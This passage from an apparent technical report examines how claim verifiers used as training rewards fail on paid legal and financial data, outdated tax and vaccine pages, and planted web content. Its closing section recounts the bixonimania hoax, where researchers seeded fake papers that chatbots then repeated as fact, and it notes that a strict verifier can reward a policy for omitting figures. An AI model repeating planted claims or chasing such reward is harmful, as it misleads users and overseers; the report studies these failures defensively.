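Copyright is another constraint, although court opinions are in the public domain. The leading case concerns headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Westlaw's editors add to opinions. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that has since closed, used them to train a competing search engine. On 29 September 2026 the federal appeals court in Philadelphia ruled that the headnotes were original enough to be protected by copyright and that ROSS's use of them was not fair use.

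Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, describes how ROSS obtained its training data. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, and labelled the passages "great", "good", "topical" or "irrelevant" according to how well they answered the question. The contractor based thousands of the questions on headnotes, and the "great" passage was usually the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. The trial court found that ROSS had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes.

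A developer could train a legal verifier on very similar data, pairing claims with passages that do or do not support them. After this ruling, taking the claims from Westlaw's headnotes without permission would be risky. Writing them directly from public-domain opinions would avoid that problem but take more work.

The ruling is narrower than a general decision on AI training. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, explains that ROSS's software was not generative, that the headnotes involved relatively little creativity, and that ROSS competed more directly with the copyright owner than the AI companies in other lawsuits do. The appeal also does not settle whether a verifier may read a headnote or a KeyCite flag and return only a verdict. A company training a legal assistant to compete with Westlaw would have particular reason to be cautious,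 because the court gave weight to the fact that ROSS aimed to compete directly.

The decision may not be final, because ROSS has asked all the judges of the appeals court to reconsider it, according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the judges misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies copyright protection when there are very few ways to express an idea.

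### Access for an assistant and for a training run

A lawyer using an AI assistant might ask a few dozen questions a day, read the answers and open the links, but training requires far more queries. A run with 10,000 questions, eight answers to each and ten claims per answer would give the verifier 800,000 claims to check. The Stanford team took five days to run its 202 questions on Westlaw by hand. At that pace, 800,000 checks would take more than 50 years.

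Developers can reduce the number of paid queries by storing each document after its first use, since answers to the same question often cite the same cases. The verifier could also search free sources first and send only the uncertain claims to the licensed database. If a tenth of the claims were uncertain, 80,000 paid checks would remain. Both methods still require a suitable contract, since permission to show passages to subscribers does not necessarily include permission to store them or use them in training.

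A publisher could avoid sharing its documents by running the verifier itself and selling the verdicts. Thomson Reuters already uses its headnotes to train its own search software. A developer who bought the verdicts would have to rely on the publisher's accuracy figures unless it could test the verifier on claims with known answers.

If paid access is too expensive to use for every claim, a developer could still use it to check a sample. Lawyers with subscriptions could check 500 claims chosen at random from those the verifier marked uncertain. If 350 proved true, the developer could estimate that about 70% of the uncertain claims that the strict default penalises are true. The developer would need to repeat the check during training, because the policy may start making different kinds of uncertain claims.

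## Financial figures that the open web cannot confirm

Investment analysts work partly from paid databases, so a verifier that searches the open web may not be able to confirm what they write. When researchers at JPMorganChase had GPT-5.2 check one firm's analyst reports against the web, it confirmed 76% of the claims, marked 5% as errors and could not verify the other 19%. Under the strict default, these reports would score 0.76. Reports by OpenAI's research agent scored 0.86 in a related check.

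Both figures come from *Deep FinResearch Bench*, which compares AI-written reports with professional ones. The researchers collected 100 analyst reports from two firms, A and B, on 25 large US companies in technology, finance and health care. Four "deep research" agents, which search the web over many steps before writing, then produced reports on the same companies and quarters, using a template based on each firm's reports.

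### How the benchmark checks a claim

GPT-5 extracts the claims from an AI-written report, together with the link cited for each. Software tries to extract the text of the linked page, and GPT-4.1 compares the claim with it. If the extraction fails, GPT-4o uses web search to look for the cited source and makes the comparison instead. The benchmark then reports three shares of all claims:

- Factuality rate: the cited source supports the claim.
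- Hallucination rate: the claim does not appear in the cited source.
- Non-verification rate: the link does not open, is too generic, or leads to a page whose content changes.

Under the benchmark's definition, a true statement can be a "hallucination". For example, one report put Amazon's shares outstanding at about 10.6 billion. Other sources support this figure, but the claim counts as a hallucination because the article the report cited does not include the number of shares.

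| Template | Agent | Factuality | Hallucination | Non-verification | Factuality, numeric claims | Factuality, descriptive claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | OpenAI | 86.0% | 11.2% | 2.9% | 84.9% | 89.4% |
| Firm A | Gemini | 69.6% | 17.3% | 13.1% | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Firm A | Grok | 53.2% | 34.1% | 12.7% | 50.2% | 61.9% |
| Firm A | Perplexity | 75.6% | 18.5% | 5.9% | 73.7% | 88.7% |
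| Firm B | OpenAI | 83.0% | 10.8% | 6.1% | 82.5% | 89.6% |
| Firm B | Gemini | 45.0% | 11.7% | 43.3% | 42.3% | 53.9% |
| Firm B | Grok | 40.6% | 45.7% | 13.7% | 39.0% | 50.7% |
| Firm B | Perplexity | 81.0% | 17.2% | 1.7% | 81.4% | 77.6% |

Numeric claims, which depend on an amount, a percentage or a date, made up 80–90% of the total. Descriptive claims, such as those about a policy change or a lawsuit, were supported more often than numeric ones in seven of the eight rows. Each report contained only two to five descriptive claims, so their rates are less certain.

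Ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) records were the largest category of hallucinated figures for both OpenAI (31%) and Gemini (19%). Firms such as MSCI and Sustainalytics produce and sell these ratings using their own methods, so a verifier cannot check them against a company's public filings.

### What the unverifiable rate reveals

For the AI-written reports, the non-verification rate mostly measures the quality of the links. Gemini's rate rose from 13.1% to 43.3% between the two templates, although the companies and quarters were the same. The second template led to somewhat different claims, but a change this large is probably due more to the pages Gemini cited.

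Scoring these claims differently can also change the ranking. On Firm B's template, Perplexity leads Gemini 0.81 to 0.45 under strict scoring, but Gemini leads 0.88 to 0.83 under the lenient default.

The 19% for Firm A's analysts means something different because their reports often lack citations, so GPT-5.2 had to search the web for evidence itself. Some of the unverifiable claims may be false and others may rely on paid databases, but the paper does not report how many. Its percentages for Firm B's analysts add up to only 56%, so they cannot be used for comparison.

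Correct answers can lack complete evidence even when the sources are public. *FinFIRST* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) graded 15 model configurations on financial search tasks, scoring the answer and the evidence separately. Of 1,150 correct answers, 201 (17.5%) had an incomplete chain of evidence. The share ranged from 8.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 34.6% for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

### Four figures in one paragraph

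Suppose an AI-written report on Norvane, an invented air-freight company listed in the US, contains this paragraph:

> Norvane reported revenue of $980 million for fiscal 2025. Adjusted earnings were $4.10 per share, ahead of the consensus estimate of $3.95. Investors value its private rival Tessaly at $2.4 billion.

| Figure | Where the evidence is | Can a free search settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Annual report | Yes |
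| Adjusted earnings | Earnings press release | Usually |
| Consensus estimate | Bloomberg, FactSet or S&P Capital IQ | Only if a news article quotes it |
| Private valuation | Investors' documents, or databases such as Capital IQ | Only if someone discloses it |

Listed US companies file their annual reports on EDGAR, the free database of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Adjusted earnings leave out costs that management considers unrepresentative. Accounting standards do not define adjusted earnings, but a company that reports them must show how it calculated them from the standard figure, usually in a press release that it also files with the SEC.

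The other two figures come from outside Norvane's accounts. A data vendor calculates the consensus by averaging brokers' forecasts. Tessaly does not have to publish accounts, so its valuation typically comes from the price investors paid for shares in the latest funding round.

A verifier limited to the open web would probably support the first two figures and return "uncertain" for the other two. The paragraph would score 0.5 under the strict default and 1 under the lenient one. Without the uncertain figures, an investor would not learn whether Norvane beat expectations or how the market prices its rival.

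### How two correct figures can disagree

A verifier may also find a second figure that appears to refute the first. Another page might put Norvane's revenue at $720 million because that figure excludes fuel surcharges. Deep FinResearch Bench reproduces a real example from a student team's report on the Canadian air-freight company Cargojet. The team gives revenue of $713 million for 2022 and explains in a footnote that this excludes fuel surcharges. A verifier that read the table without the footnote could reject the correct total from Cargojet's accounts. It could also miss that the figures are in Canadian dollars.

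Adjusted earnings are harder to compare because companies and vendors make different adjustments. If Norvane earned $3.40 per share under standard accounting rules, it could report adjusted earnings of $4.10 by adding back $0.30 of restructuring costs and $0.40 of stock-based pay. A vendor that treats stock-based pay as an ordinary cost would report $3.70. If analysts' consensus forecast was $3.95, the company's figure would beat it and the vendor's would miss it, so the comparison is valid only if the forecasts define earnings the same way as the reported figure.

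The consensus also depends on which forecasts the vendor includes. Five forecasts of $3.80, $3.90, $3.95, $4.00 and $4.10 average $3.95, but a vendor that omits the lowest would publish $3.99. Either figure may change the next day if a broker revises its forecast.

Reporting periods cause similar problems. If Norvane's fiscal year ends in June, a database that converts results to calendar years will show different revenue for 2025. Tessaly's valuation depends on whether it includes the money just raised. If investors put in $300 million, the company could be worth $2.4 billion after the investment and $2.1 billion before it.

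A difference in definitions probably also explains one of the "errors" in the professional reports. An analyst's table gave CVS's 2023 operating income as $14,599 million, while the company reported $13,743 million. GPT-5.2 classed the claim as an error because the gap exceeded its 1% tolerance. The $856 million gap equals the sum of two items in CVS's accounts for that year, $507 million of restructuring charges and a $349 million loss on assets held for sale. The analyst apparently left out both.

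Even expert-written reference answers can depend on a definition. Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2*, a test of AI agents on analysts' tasks, asks whether the insurer Centene had to pay rebates to policyholders in 2020 or 2025. US insurers owe rebates if they spend too little of their premiums on medical care. The reference answer is no for both years. One model answered that Centene owed no rebates as a single company, but that some of its local plans paid them, including $87.5 million in Missouri in 2025. This answer failed the checks for both years.

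*LiveSearch* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how often agents with ordinary web search could find the values that a professional data service gives. The questions covered share prices, funds, indices and interest rates. The researchers had removed question types that every model in an earlier trial answered correctly. Six models answered between 70.9% and 76.7% of the questions correctly.

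The agents rarely failed for lack of searching, since they usually compared two or three pages. They more often returned a figure with a different definition or date:

- For the yield on two-year Chinese government bonds, some agents used an aggregator's 1.247% and missed the official 1.2439%.
- For a rarely traded Hong Kong share, agents reported a day with no trades instead of the last day with some.
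- For the value of a US share's daily trading, agents multiplied the number of shares traded by the closing price, although the trades took place at various prices during the day.

### How VeriFin checks a calculation

Hall, Shome and Eiers (2026), in *VeriFin*, describe a verifier that establishes what a figure means before checking it. It handles numerical answers about US company filings and relies on XBRL, a format in which companies label the numbers in their accounts with a concept, a period and a unit. The check has four steps:

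1. A language model reads the question and passages from the filing, then writes a plan that names the metric, period, unit, formula and inputs.
2. Software looks for each input among the XBRL figures. The concept, period and unit must all match, and the software uses the value in the filing, not the one the language model read.
3. The software looks for an independent source for the formula. This can be the question itself, the calculation rules in the filing's XBRL data, a registry of standard metrics, or a definition in the filing's text.
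4. Z3, a program that determines whether a set of mathematical conditions can all be true together, compares the result with the answer.

One question asks for Apple's total operating expenses in fiscal 2025. The filing gives $34,550 million for research and development and $27,601 million for selling, general and administrative costs. If the model's answer is *v*, in millions of dollars, Z3 receives these conditions:

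*x*₁ = 34,550; *x*₂ = 27,601; *e* = *x*₁ + *x*₂; |*e* − *v*| ≤ 0.5

An answer of 62,151 satisfies all of them, so VeriFin accepts it. It would reject 57,467, which is the previous year's total.

The tolerance of 0.5 is half the smallest unit in the filing. Taken literally, this rule would also reject "about $62.2 billion", which is $49 million too high but a normal way to round the figure. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) proposes marking a number as "verified" only if it matches a structured record under a stated rule, which may require an exact match or permit rounding. If the record gives the Philippines' economic growth in 2024 as 5.7%, "6%" passes under a rule that allows rounding to whole numbers and fails under one that requires an exact match.

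If an input is missing, VeriFin abstains and reports which one, even if the filing has the same concept for a different year. It could check the revenue in the Norvane paragraph but would have to abstain on the consensus and on Tessaly's valuation, because neither is in Norvane's filings. It would probably also abstain on adjusted earnings, since companies do not normally tag adjusted figures in XBRL.

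### VeriFin's results

Hall and colleagues tested VeriFin on answers from six models to three sets of questions. They built one set, XBRLFiling, from calculations in the filings of 28 US companies, and took the others from existing benchmarks. These are the results for the strongest answer model and one of the weakest:

| Answer model | Questions | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Abstentions |
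|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | XBRLFiling (600) | 560 | 0 | 37 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | FinanceBench (67) | 34 | 0 | 6 | 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | TAT-DQA (403) | 282 | 0 | 28 | 80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | XBRLFiling (600) | 35 | 0 | 73 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | FinanceBench (67) | 10 | 0 | 7 | 34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TAT-DQA (403) | 62 | 0 | 71 | 152 |

VeriFin accepted no answer known to be wrong in any of the 18 combinations of model and question set. A language model acting as judge was far less reliable. When another model, Qwen3-30B, answered the XBRLFiling questions, the judge accepted 166 correct answers and 87 wrong ones, while VeriFin accepted 304 correct answers and no wrong ones.

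VeriFin's rejections deserve less trust. It rejected 40 of GPT-5.5's answers on XBRLFiling, and 37 of them were correct. In some false rejections, the plan specified the wrong problem, which Z3 then solved correctly. VeriFin checked one correct answer for fiscal 2025 against figures for 2026. In another case, it mistook the net value of a company's property and equipment for the gross value and applied an inappropriate depreciation adjustment.

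If VeriFin supplied a training reward, GPT-5.5 would lose credit for those 37 correct answers under both the strict and the lenient default.

Another reason VeriFin abstained on few XBRLFiling questions is that the researchers built them from the same XBRL calculation rules that VeriFin uses to find formulas. On FinanceBench, VeriFin abstained on 18% to 51% of questions, depending on the answer model. In several of the abstentions the researchers reviewed, the filing contained the necessary values, but VeriFin could not connect them to the concepts in the question.

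### Whether paid data tools improve accuracy

Filings cannot confirm a consensus estimate, so a verifier would need access to a vendor's data. A data connector lets an agent query a database instead of reading web pages. The service behind *LiveSearch* offers 96 such tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to link models to outside software. The agent specifies the security and the dates, and the service returns a structured record. This removes much of the doubt about a figure's period and unit, although the agent still has to choose the right field.

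LiveSearch used the service only to produce the reference answers and did not give the agents access to it, so its results do not show how much a connector would help.

Hu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) come closer to a direct comparison in *FinSearchComp*. They tested the model DeepSeek-R1 on DeepSeek's own website and in Tencent's assistant YuanBao, which adds a plugin for financial data.

| Type of question | Web search only | With the financial plugin |
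|---|---|---|
| Current data, such as the latest closing price | 37.3 | 69.2 |
| A single historical figure | 35.2 | 40.3 |
| Complex historical questions | 14.0 | 13.9 |

The plugin probably explains much of the gain on current data, but the products may differ in other ways, including their search engines. The tests date from August 2025, and newer models may use such tools better. One of the complex questions is in which month between January 2010 and April 2025 the S&P 500 index rose most. The model has to collect and compare 184 months of data to answer it, so access to prices is not enough.

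More recent results also suggest that lack of access to data is only part of the problem. In June 2026 the best model on Vals AI's test, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 57.9%. The agents could search EDGAR and the web, look up share prices and use a calculator, but had no subscription database. The best scores were above 70% on analysis of company earnings, but in the low 20s on financial modelling and on comparisons of past acquisitions. Vals AI attributes the low scores to long chains of reasoning and arithmetic, so a paid database would not necessarily raise them.

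Better software can also find more on the open web. *FinNextAssist* (2026) reports that general models with web access scored at most 13.3 out of 100 on any measure in a test that combines financial data of several types and dates. The paper's own specialised assistant, which also used the web, scored between 43 and 52 on three of the four measures.

Paid data can be wrong as well. The experts who built FinSearchComp compared several sources for each answer because they had found inconsistencies and calculation errors even in well-known professional databases.

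None of these studies tested a claim verifier with and without paid data. A FactSet connector could probably turn the uncertain verdict on Norvane's consensus estimate into a definite one, if the licence allowed automated queries. But if the report's $3.95 came from Bloomberg and FactSet's average was $3.99, the verifier might refute a correct claim. To avoid this, the report would have to name the vendor and the date of the estimate, and the verifier would need access to that vendor's past figures.

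## A tax deduction and a vaccine schedule that changed: out-of-date evidence

In October 2024 the US tax authority announced that a single person could deduct $15,000 from taxable income for 2025. A law signed on 4 July 2025 raised the amount to $15,750 for all of 2025. Copies of the old announcement are still online, and a verifier that finds one will probably mark the correct figure as refuted. Unlike a consensus estimate in a paid database, the announcement is free to read. It is also official and on the right subject, so the verifier is unlikely to return "uncertain".

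### The standard deduction for 2025

The standard deduction is a flat amount that US taxpayers can subtract from their income instead of listing individual expenses. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) adjusts it for inflation each autumn. For tax year 2025, IRS (2024) announced $15,000 for a single person, $400 more than the year before, and $30,000 for a married couple filing jointly. A July 2025 law raised those amounts to $15,750 and $31,500, according to the IRS's *One, Big, Beautiful Bill provisions*. Three months later, IRS (2025) announced still higher amounts for 2026.

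Suppose a model writes that the standard deduction for a single person is $15,750 for tax year 2025. The verdict depends on which document the verifier finds:

| Document | Amount for a single person | Verdict on $15,750 | Verdict on $15,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRS announcement, October 2024 | $15,000 | Refuted | Supported |
| IRS page on the July 2025 law | $15,750 | Supported | Refuted |
| Search snippet with only the 2026 amount | $16,100 | Uncertain, or refuted if the verifier overlooks the year | The same |

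A news article may be the most useful page for a verifier. Axios' *IRS releases new tax brackets, increases tax deductions* (2025) gives the revised 2025 amounts and mentions the original ones, so a reader can see why other pages show different figures.

A verifier that finds both IRS figures without such an explanation may still reject the correct claim. Under VeriScore's rule for conflicting evidence, one outdated page among ten results makes the claim inconclusive. If each result had a 10% chance of being outdated, independently of the others, all ten would be current only 35% of the time.

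In training, an outdated page can do more harm than a missing one. Suppose a policy writes eight short answers, four with the correct $15,750 and four with the outdated $15,000, and the verifier finds only the October 2024 announcement. The correct answers get an advantage of −1 and the wrong ones +1. This happens under the strict default, the lenient default and exclusion, because all three accept a verdict of "refuted". If the verifier finds both figures and returns "uncertain" for all eight answers, the policy learns nothing about which is right. Under the strict default, it would also earn more reward by leaving the amount out. A taxpayer who used the old figure would pay tax on an extra $750 of income, which costs $165 at a 22% rate.

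Specifying "tax year 2025" does not fully solve the problem, because whether a claim about a rule is correct depends on both the period the rule covers and the date of the claim. An adviser who gave the figure as $15,000 in May 2025 was right at the time, but Congress later changed the amount for that year, so a model that gives the same figure now is wrong. A claim that refers only to "the 2025 deduction" is also ambiguous, because a return filed in 2025 normally covers 2024, when the amount was $14,600.

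### The childhood vaccine schedule

For the tax deduction, a verifier only has to find the latest law. But the US childhood vaccine schedule changed several times in 2025 and 2026, and authorities disagreed about it.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, has published the schedule since 1995. Until recently, a committee of outside experts called the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) voted on changes, and the CDC's director decided whether to adopt them. The Congressional Research Service traces most of the recent events in *Changes to CDC Vaccine Recommendations in 2025 and 2026* (2026) and *The 2026 Childhood Immunization Schedule* (2026).

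| Date | Event | Effect on the federal schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 27 May 2025 | Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. announces on X that the CDC will stop recommending COVID-19 vaccines for children and pregnant women | The CDC's pages leave the decision about children to parents and doctors |
| 9 June 2025 | Kennedy removes all 17 members of ACIP and later appoints new ones | None immediately |
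| December 2025 | The new committee votes to end the universal recommendation of hepatitis B vaccine at birth | The CDC adopts the change |
| 5 January 2026 | The CDC's acting director approves a new schedule without a committee vote | Vaccines against 11 diseases remain recommended for all children |
| 16 March 2026 | A federal judge in Massachusetts suspends the January schedule, 13 committee appointments and the new committee's votes | An earlier schedule applies again |
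| 29 May 2026 | An executive order calls the January proposals a "guiding resource" and tells the CDC and ACIP to review them | None immediately |
| 10 August 2026 | Another executive order calls for proposed changes within 90 days | None immediately |

The advice on rotavirus, which can cause severe diarrhoea in young children, is one example. Until 5 January 2026, the CDC recommended the vaccine for all infants without a medical reason to avoid it. It then left the decision to parents and doctors until the court order of 16 March restored the universal recommendation. In summer 2026, a verifier that always trusted the newer page would therefore have chosen one from February 2026 over one from 2025, even though the 2025 page matched the rule in force.

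### Which authority counts

The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), the main professional body for US pediatricians, did not follow the January change. It published its own schedule on 26 January 2026, recommending vaccines against 18 diseases, according to AJMC's *AAP Breaks With CDC, Maintains Broader 2026 Childhood and Adolescent Vaccine Schedule* (2026). Becker's Hospital Review's *Pediatric group breaks with CDC’s revised vaccine schedule* (2026) reports that at least 28 state health departments said they would follow the AAP instead of the CDC. By March, KFF's *The Court’s Opening Shot on Federal Vaccine Policy Changes* (2026) counted 30 states that no longer used the CDC as their benchmark for some or all childhood vaccines.

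In February 2026, the claim "US health authorities recommend the rotavirus vaccine for all infants" therefore had no single correct verdict, because the AAP's schedule supported it and the CDC's refuted it. A parent in Illinois could reasonably rely on the state, which still endorsed the AAP schedule in August (Illinois Department of Public Health, *IDPH Reaffirms Existing Child Immunization Schedule Based on Science*, 2026). A question about insurance or pharmacists might have a different answer, because many federal and state laws refer to the CDC's or ACIP's recommendations when they set out which vaccines insurers must cover or who may give them.

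The judge objected to the process behind the changes and did not rule on which vaccines children should have. Georgetown CCF's *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee* (2026) explains that he suspended the changes because the plaintiffs, who include the AAP, were likely to win their case and to suffer irreparable harm in the meantime. A verifier that searched only PubMed would probably miss both the January change and its suspension, since neither depended on a new trial of the rotavirus vaccine.

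After the ruling, even well-informed organisations disagreed about which schedule applied. Immunize.org's *CDC restores official U.S. immunization schedules to July 2, 2025, versions* (2026) reports that the CDC went back to its schedules of 2 July 2025. The Congressional Research Service describes the restored schedules as mostly those of January 2025, with some changes from April and May 2025. These two descriptions are broadly compatible, but Georgetown CCF dated the restored schedule to June 2024.

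They also differed on COVID-19 vaccines. The American College of Physicians' *Federal Judge Blocks Immunization Schedule Changes, Stays ACIP Member Appointments* (2026), an announcement from the plaintiffs' side, appears to treat the ruling as overturning Kennedy's May 2025 directive. The Congressional Research Service and Immunize.org treat the May change as still in force. Their account is more convincing because it matches the schedule the CDC restored.

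Reports of the August executive order conflict more sharply. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs order shrinking childhood vaccination schedule* reports that the order cut the number of vaccines from 18 to 11. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the schedule had not changed, because the order only asked a federal task force to propose changes. The Inquirer's account fits the legal position better, since the court's suspension was still in place. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports that it remained in place on 6 October, when the government asked an appeals court to lift the block on Kennedy's committee appointments.

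A verifier that found only the Examiner's article could mark a correct claim about the CDC schedule as refuted. If it found both articles, "uncertain" would be a reasonable verdict until it had read the order and checked the status of the lawsuit.

### From a new rule to a new search result

After a rule changes, the official page, the search index and other websites can each take a different length of time to update. A verifier's search results won't all show the new rule until all of them have.

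The new deduction became law on 4 July 2025, but the IRS's next annual announcement of tax amounts came 97 days later, though its page about the law may have appeared much sooner. The CDC took down the January vaccine schedule on the day of the court order, according to AAFP (2026), a guide for family doctors. Immunize.org did not report the return of the old schedule until late April, when some CDC pages were still out of date. In May 2025, the announcement on X came before the CDC changed its web pages, so even a verifier that read the official site could have missed it.

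A search engine adds to the delay because it searches stored copies of pages, which it refreshes only at intervals. An official page may already have the new figure while the search snippet still shows the old one. A verifier can avoid this by opening the live page, which takes longer than reading the snippet. The delay is worse with a fixed collection of documents, such as a saved copy of Wikipedia or PubMed, because it is not updated until someone replaces it.

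Other websites may never be updated. In December 2025, the hospital group TriHealth still displayed the *Recommended Child and Adolescent Immunization Schedule for Ages 18 Years or Younger* (2024) below a visitor policy notice dated September 2025. A verifier that applied the notice's date to the whole page would have mistaken an old schedule for a recent one.

Old news articles need different treatment. In August 2026, Journal of Accountancy's *Annual inflation adjustments announced for tax year 2025* (2024) still gave the $30,000 deduction for couples. The article correctly records what the IRS announced in October 2024, and its publisher has no particular reason to rewrite it. A verifier makes an error when it uses the article as evidence of the current amount.

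An article can also be out of date when it is published. CIDRAP's *Trump executive order directs CDC to ‘realign’ childhood vaccine recommendations*, which covers the order of 29 May 2026, reports that the government had not appealed against the March ruling, although it had done so on 29 April.

### Why most pages may have the old rule

A verifier that settles conflicts by choosing the answer most pages give favours the old rule, because pages about it have had more time to accumulate. Suppose 40 pages give the old deduction when the law changes, nobody corrects them, and eight pages with the new amount appear each month. It would take five months for 40 pages to give the new amount, so a majority vote over all the pages would be wrong until early December 2025.

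The verifier reads only a few of these pages. If 60% of the available pages are outdated and it reads ten at random, the old amount will have a majority 63% of the time and the new amount 17%, with ties making up the rest. Reading more pages makes this worse, because a larger sample is more likely to have an outdated majority. A search engine that ranks pages partly by the links they have collected could favour the old ones further.

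Agreement between the pages is also weak evidence, because they are not independent. Forty articles that repeat the October 2024 announcement are barely stronger evidence than the announcement alone, and one page based on the new law is enough to show that they are out of date.

A change and its reversal can also get different amounts of publicity. The January vaccine schedule came with a formal decision and wide news coverage. When the CDC restored the old schedule, it told its partners it would not issue a formal communication about the change. So a search for "CDC childhood vaccine schedule 2026" could easily return more pages about the January version than about its withdrawal.

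The language model that judges the evidence may also have learned the old rule, as Claude apparently had with Oklahoma's Medicaid limit. Verifiers often keep a verdict without evidence for it, so a model that learned the $15,000 figure might still rely on it when the search returns nothing.

### Remedies and their costs

The extraction step could add the missing dates and the authority to each claim. "The deduction is $15,750" would become "under the law in force on 5 December 2026, the standard deduction for a single person is $15,750 for tax year 2025". The rotavirus claim would name the CDC, the AAP or a state. These additions would make the correct verdict clearer, but the extractor would have to infer details that the answer may not contain, and a wrong inference could turn a true claim into a false one. Longer claims are also more likely to be judged uncertain.

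The verifier could then check when each rule took effect and whether a later decision replaced or suspended it. This is safer than sorting pages by date. The IRS announcement of the 2026 amounts is newer than the July 2025 law but covers a different year, and the August executive order is newer than the court's ruling but did not cancel it. The verifier would need to identify which decisions override others, as a legal citator does for court cases. It would also need a history of past versions, like the one that would distinguish a repealed article of the Ukrainian codes from an invented one.

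Some organisations mark their own outdated guidance. The Public Health Communications Collaborative's *What to Know About Changes to the Pediatric Immunization Schedule* (2026) now opens with a notice that all federal vaccine changes made between June 2025 and March 2026 are on hold. A verifier that retrieves only a snippet from lower on the page would miss the notice, and the snippet could still describe the January change as current.

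A verifier can also use official lists of changes. CDC's *Child Immunization Schedule Addendum* (2025) lists new and updated recommendations since 24 October 2024, so a verifier can look for changes to one vaccine without comparing whole schedules. But the CDC designed the addendum for ACIP's recommendations, so it may miss changes made in other ways. The May 2025 directive and the January 2026 schedule bypassed that committee, and the March 2026 decision came from a judge.

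A verifier would therefore have to follow several sources, including the CDC, the White House and the courts. Georgetown Law's *American Academy of Pediatrics et al v. Kennedy et al* lists 23 major filings in the Massachusetts case. Law360's *State Coalition Can Pursue Challenge To HHS Vax Overhaul* reports that a California judge has allowed a group of states to continue a separate lawsuit over the vaccine changes. A person or program would have to read these documents and decide which claims they affect.

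Developers store verdicts to avoid repeating searches, but a verdict from June 2025 that $15,750 is wrong became incorrect a month later. An expiry date limits how long such an error can last. If a developer stores 10,000 verdicts and rechecks each one every 30 days, that takes about 122,000 checks a year, and a change at a random time goes unnoticed for 15 days on average. Yearly checks cut the number to 10,000 but raise the average delay to six months. A verdict stored in June 2025 with a one-year expiry would have lasted past the usual April 2026 deadline for tax returns. Rechecking doesn't help if the search returns the same outdated page.

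Giving different claims different expiry dates would take less work. A verdict about a drug's chemical formula could last for years, while one about a tax amount could expire each October and whenever Congress passes a tax law. The developer would have to record which rule each verdict depends on. For the vaccine schedule, the verifier could schedule a new check for 8 November 2026, when the 90 days in the August order run out, but the appeals court could rule on any day.

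## An invented disease and other weak web evidence

In spring 2024 several AI chatbots told users about bixonimania, a rare condition that supposedly turns the eyelids pink after long exposure to blue light. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, had invented the disease to show her students how text on the web ends up in language models' answers. Unlike the old tax announcement, which was correct when the IRS published it, the pages about bixonimania were false from the start.

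### What the researchers posted

Osmanovic Thunström's team put two posts on the blogging site Medium and two papers on a preprint server, which publishes studies without peer review, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. The first paper, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), describes software that recognises the disease in photographs with 92% accuracy. The paper also estimates that about 1 in 90,000 people have the disease. The second, *Bixonimania* (2024), reports a randomised trial in which blue light increased pigmentation around the eyes.

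Anyone who read the papers in full could tell that they were fake. The first includes the statement "this entire paper is made up" immediately after the 92% figure. The second describes recruiting "fifty made-up individuals" and lists the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation as its funder. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says that the lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser".

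The abstracts are much less obviously fake. The trial's abstract reports a statistically significant result and suggests that blue light causes the disease. Readers need some background knowledge to spot the clues. The abstract gives the wavelength of blue light as 500–700 nanometres, which is mostly green to red, and mentions skin types Q and Z on a scale that runs from I to VI.

### Which systems repeated it

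In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms fitted. Futurism also lists the search engine Perplexity. Some answers were to questions that named bixonimania, and others were to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light. The first preprint appeared on 26 April and the trial on 6 May, so most of the April answers probably drew on the blog posts alone.

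When Osmanovic Thunström described pink eyelids, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania, the invented disease, only after she had ruled those out and mentioned her screen use.

The hoax then entered a peer-reviewed journal. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024), in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, studied 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes. In one sentence of their discussion, they call bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition and cite the fake trial. Osmanovic Thunström believes that this made language models treat the disease as more credible, though she gives no measurements.

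The journal, *Cureus*, retracted the article on 30 March 2026, and *Nature* reported the experiment a week later. On 10 April the preprint server withdrew the trial by the fictitious Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024). Several AI systems began to answer correctly, but not consistently. Futurism reports that ChatGPT's answer to *Nature* described the disease as probably made up, but its answer a few days later described it as real.

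These accounts quote individual answers, so they show that planted pages can reach users but not how often this happens. But it can happen quickly. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) mentions a journalist who put a false claim on a personal web page and found AI assistants repeating it within a day.

### From a fake abstract to a "supported" verdict

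Suppose that in June 2024 a model wrote "bixonimania is linked to blue light exposure", and VeriScore searched Google for the sentence. Because the name is unusual, nearly all the relevant results would have come from the hoax. Their snippets would have contained the claim, and probably no result would have contradicted it, because doctors don't publish papers refuting a disease they haven't heard of. VeriScore's rules would then label the claim "supported".

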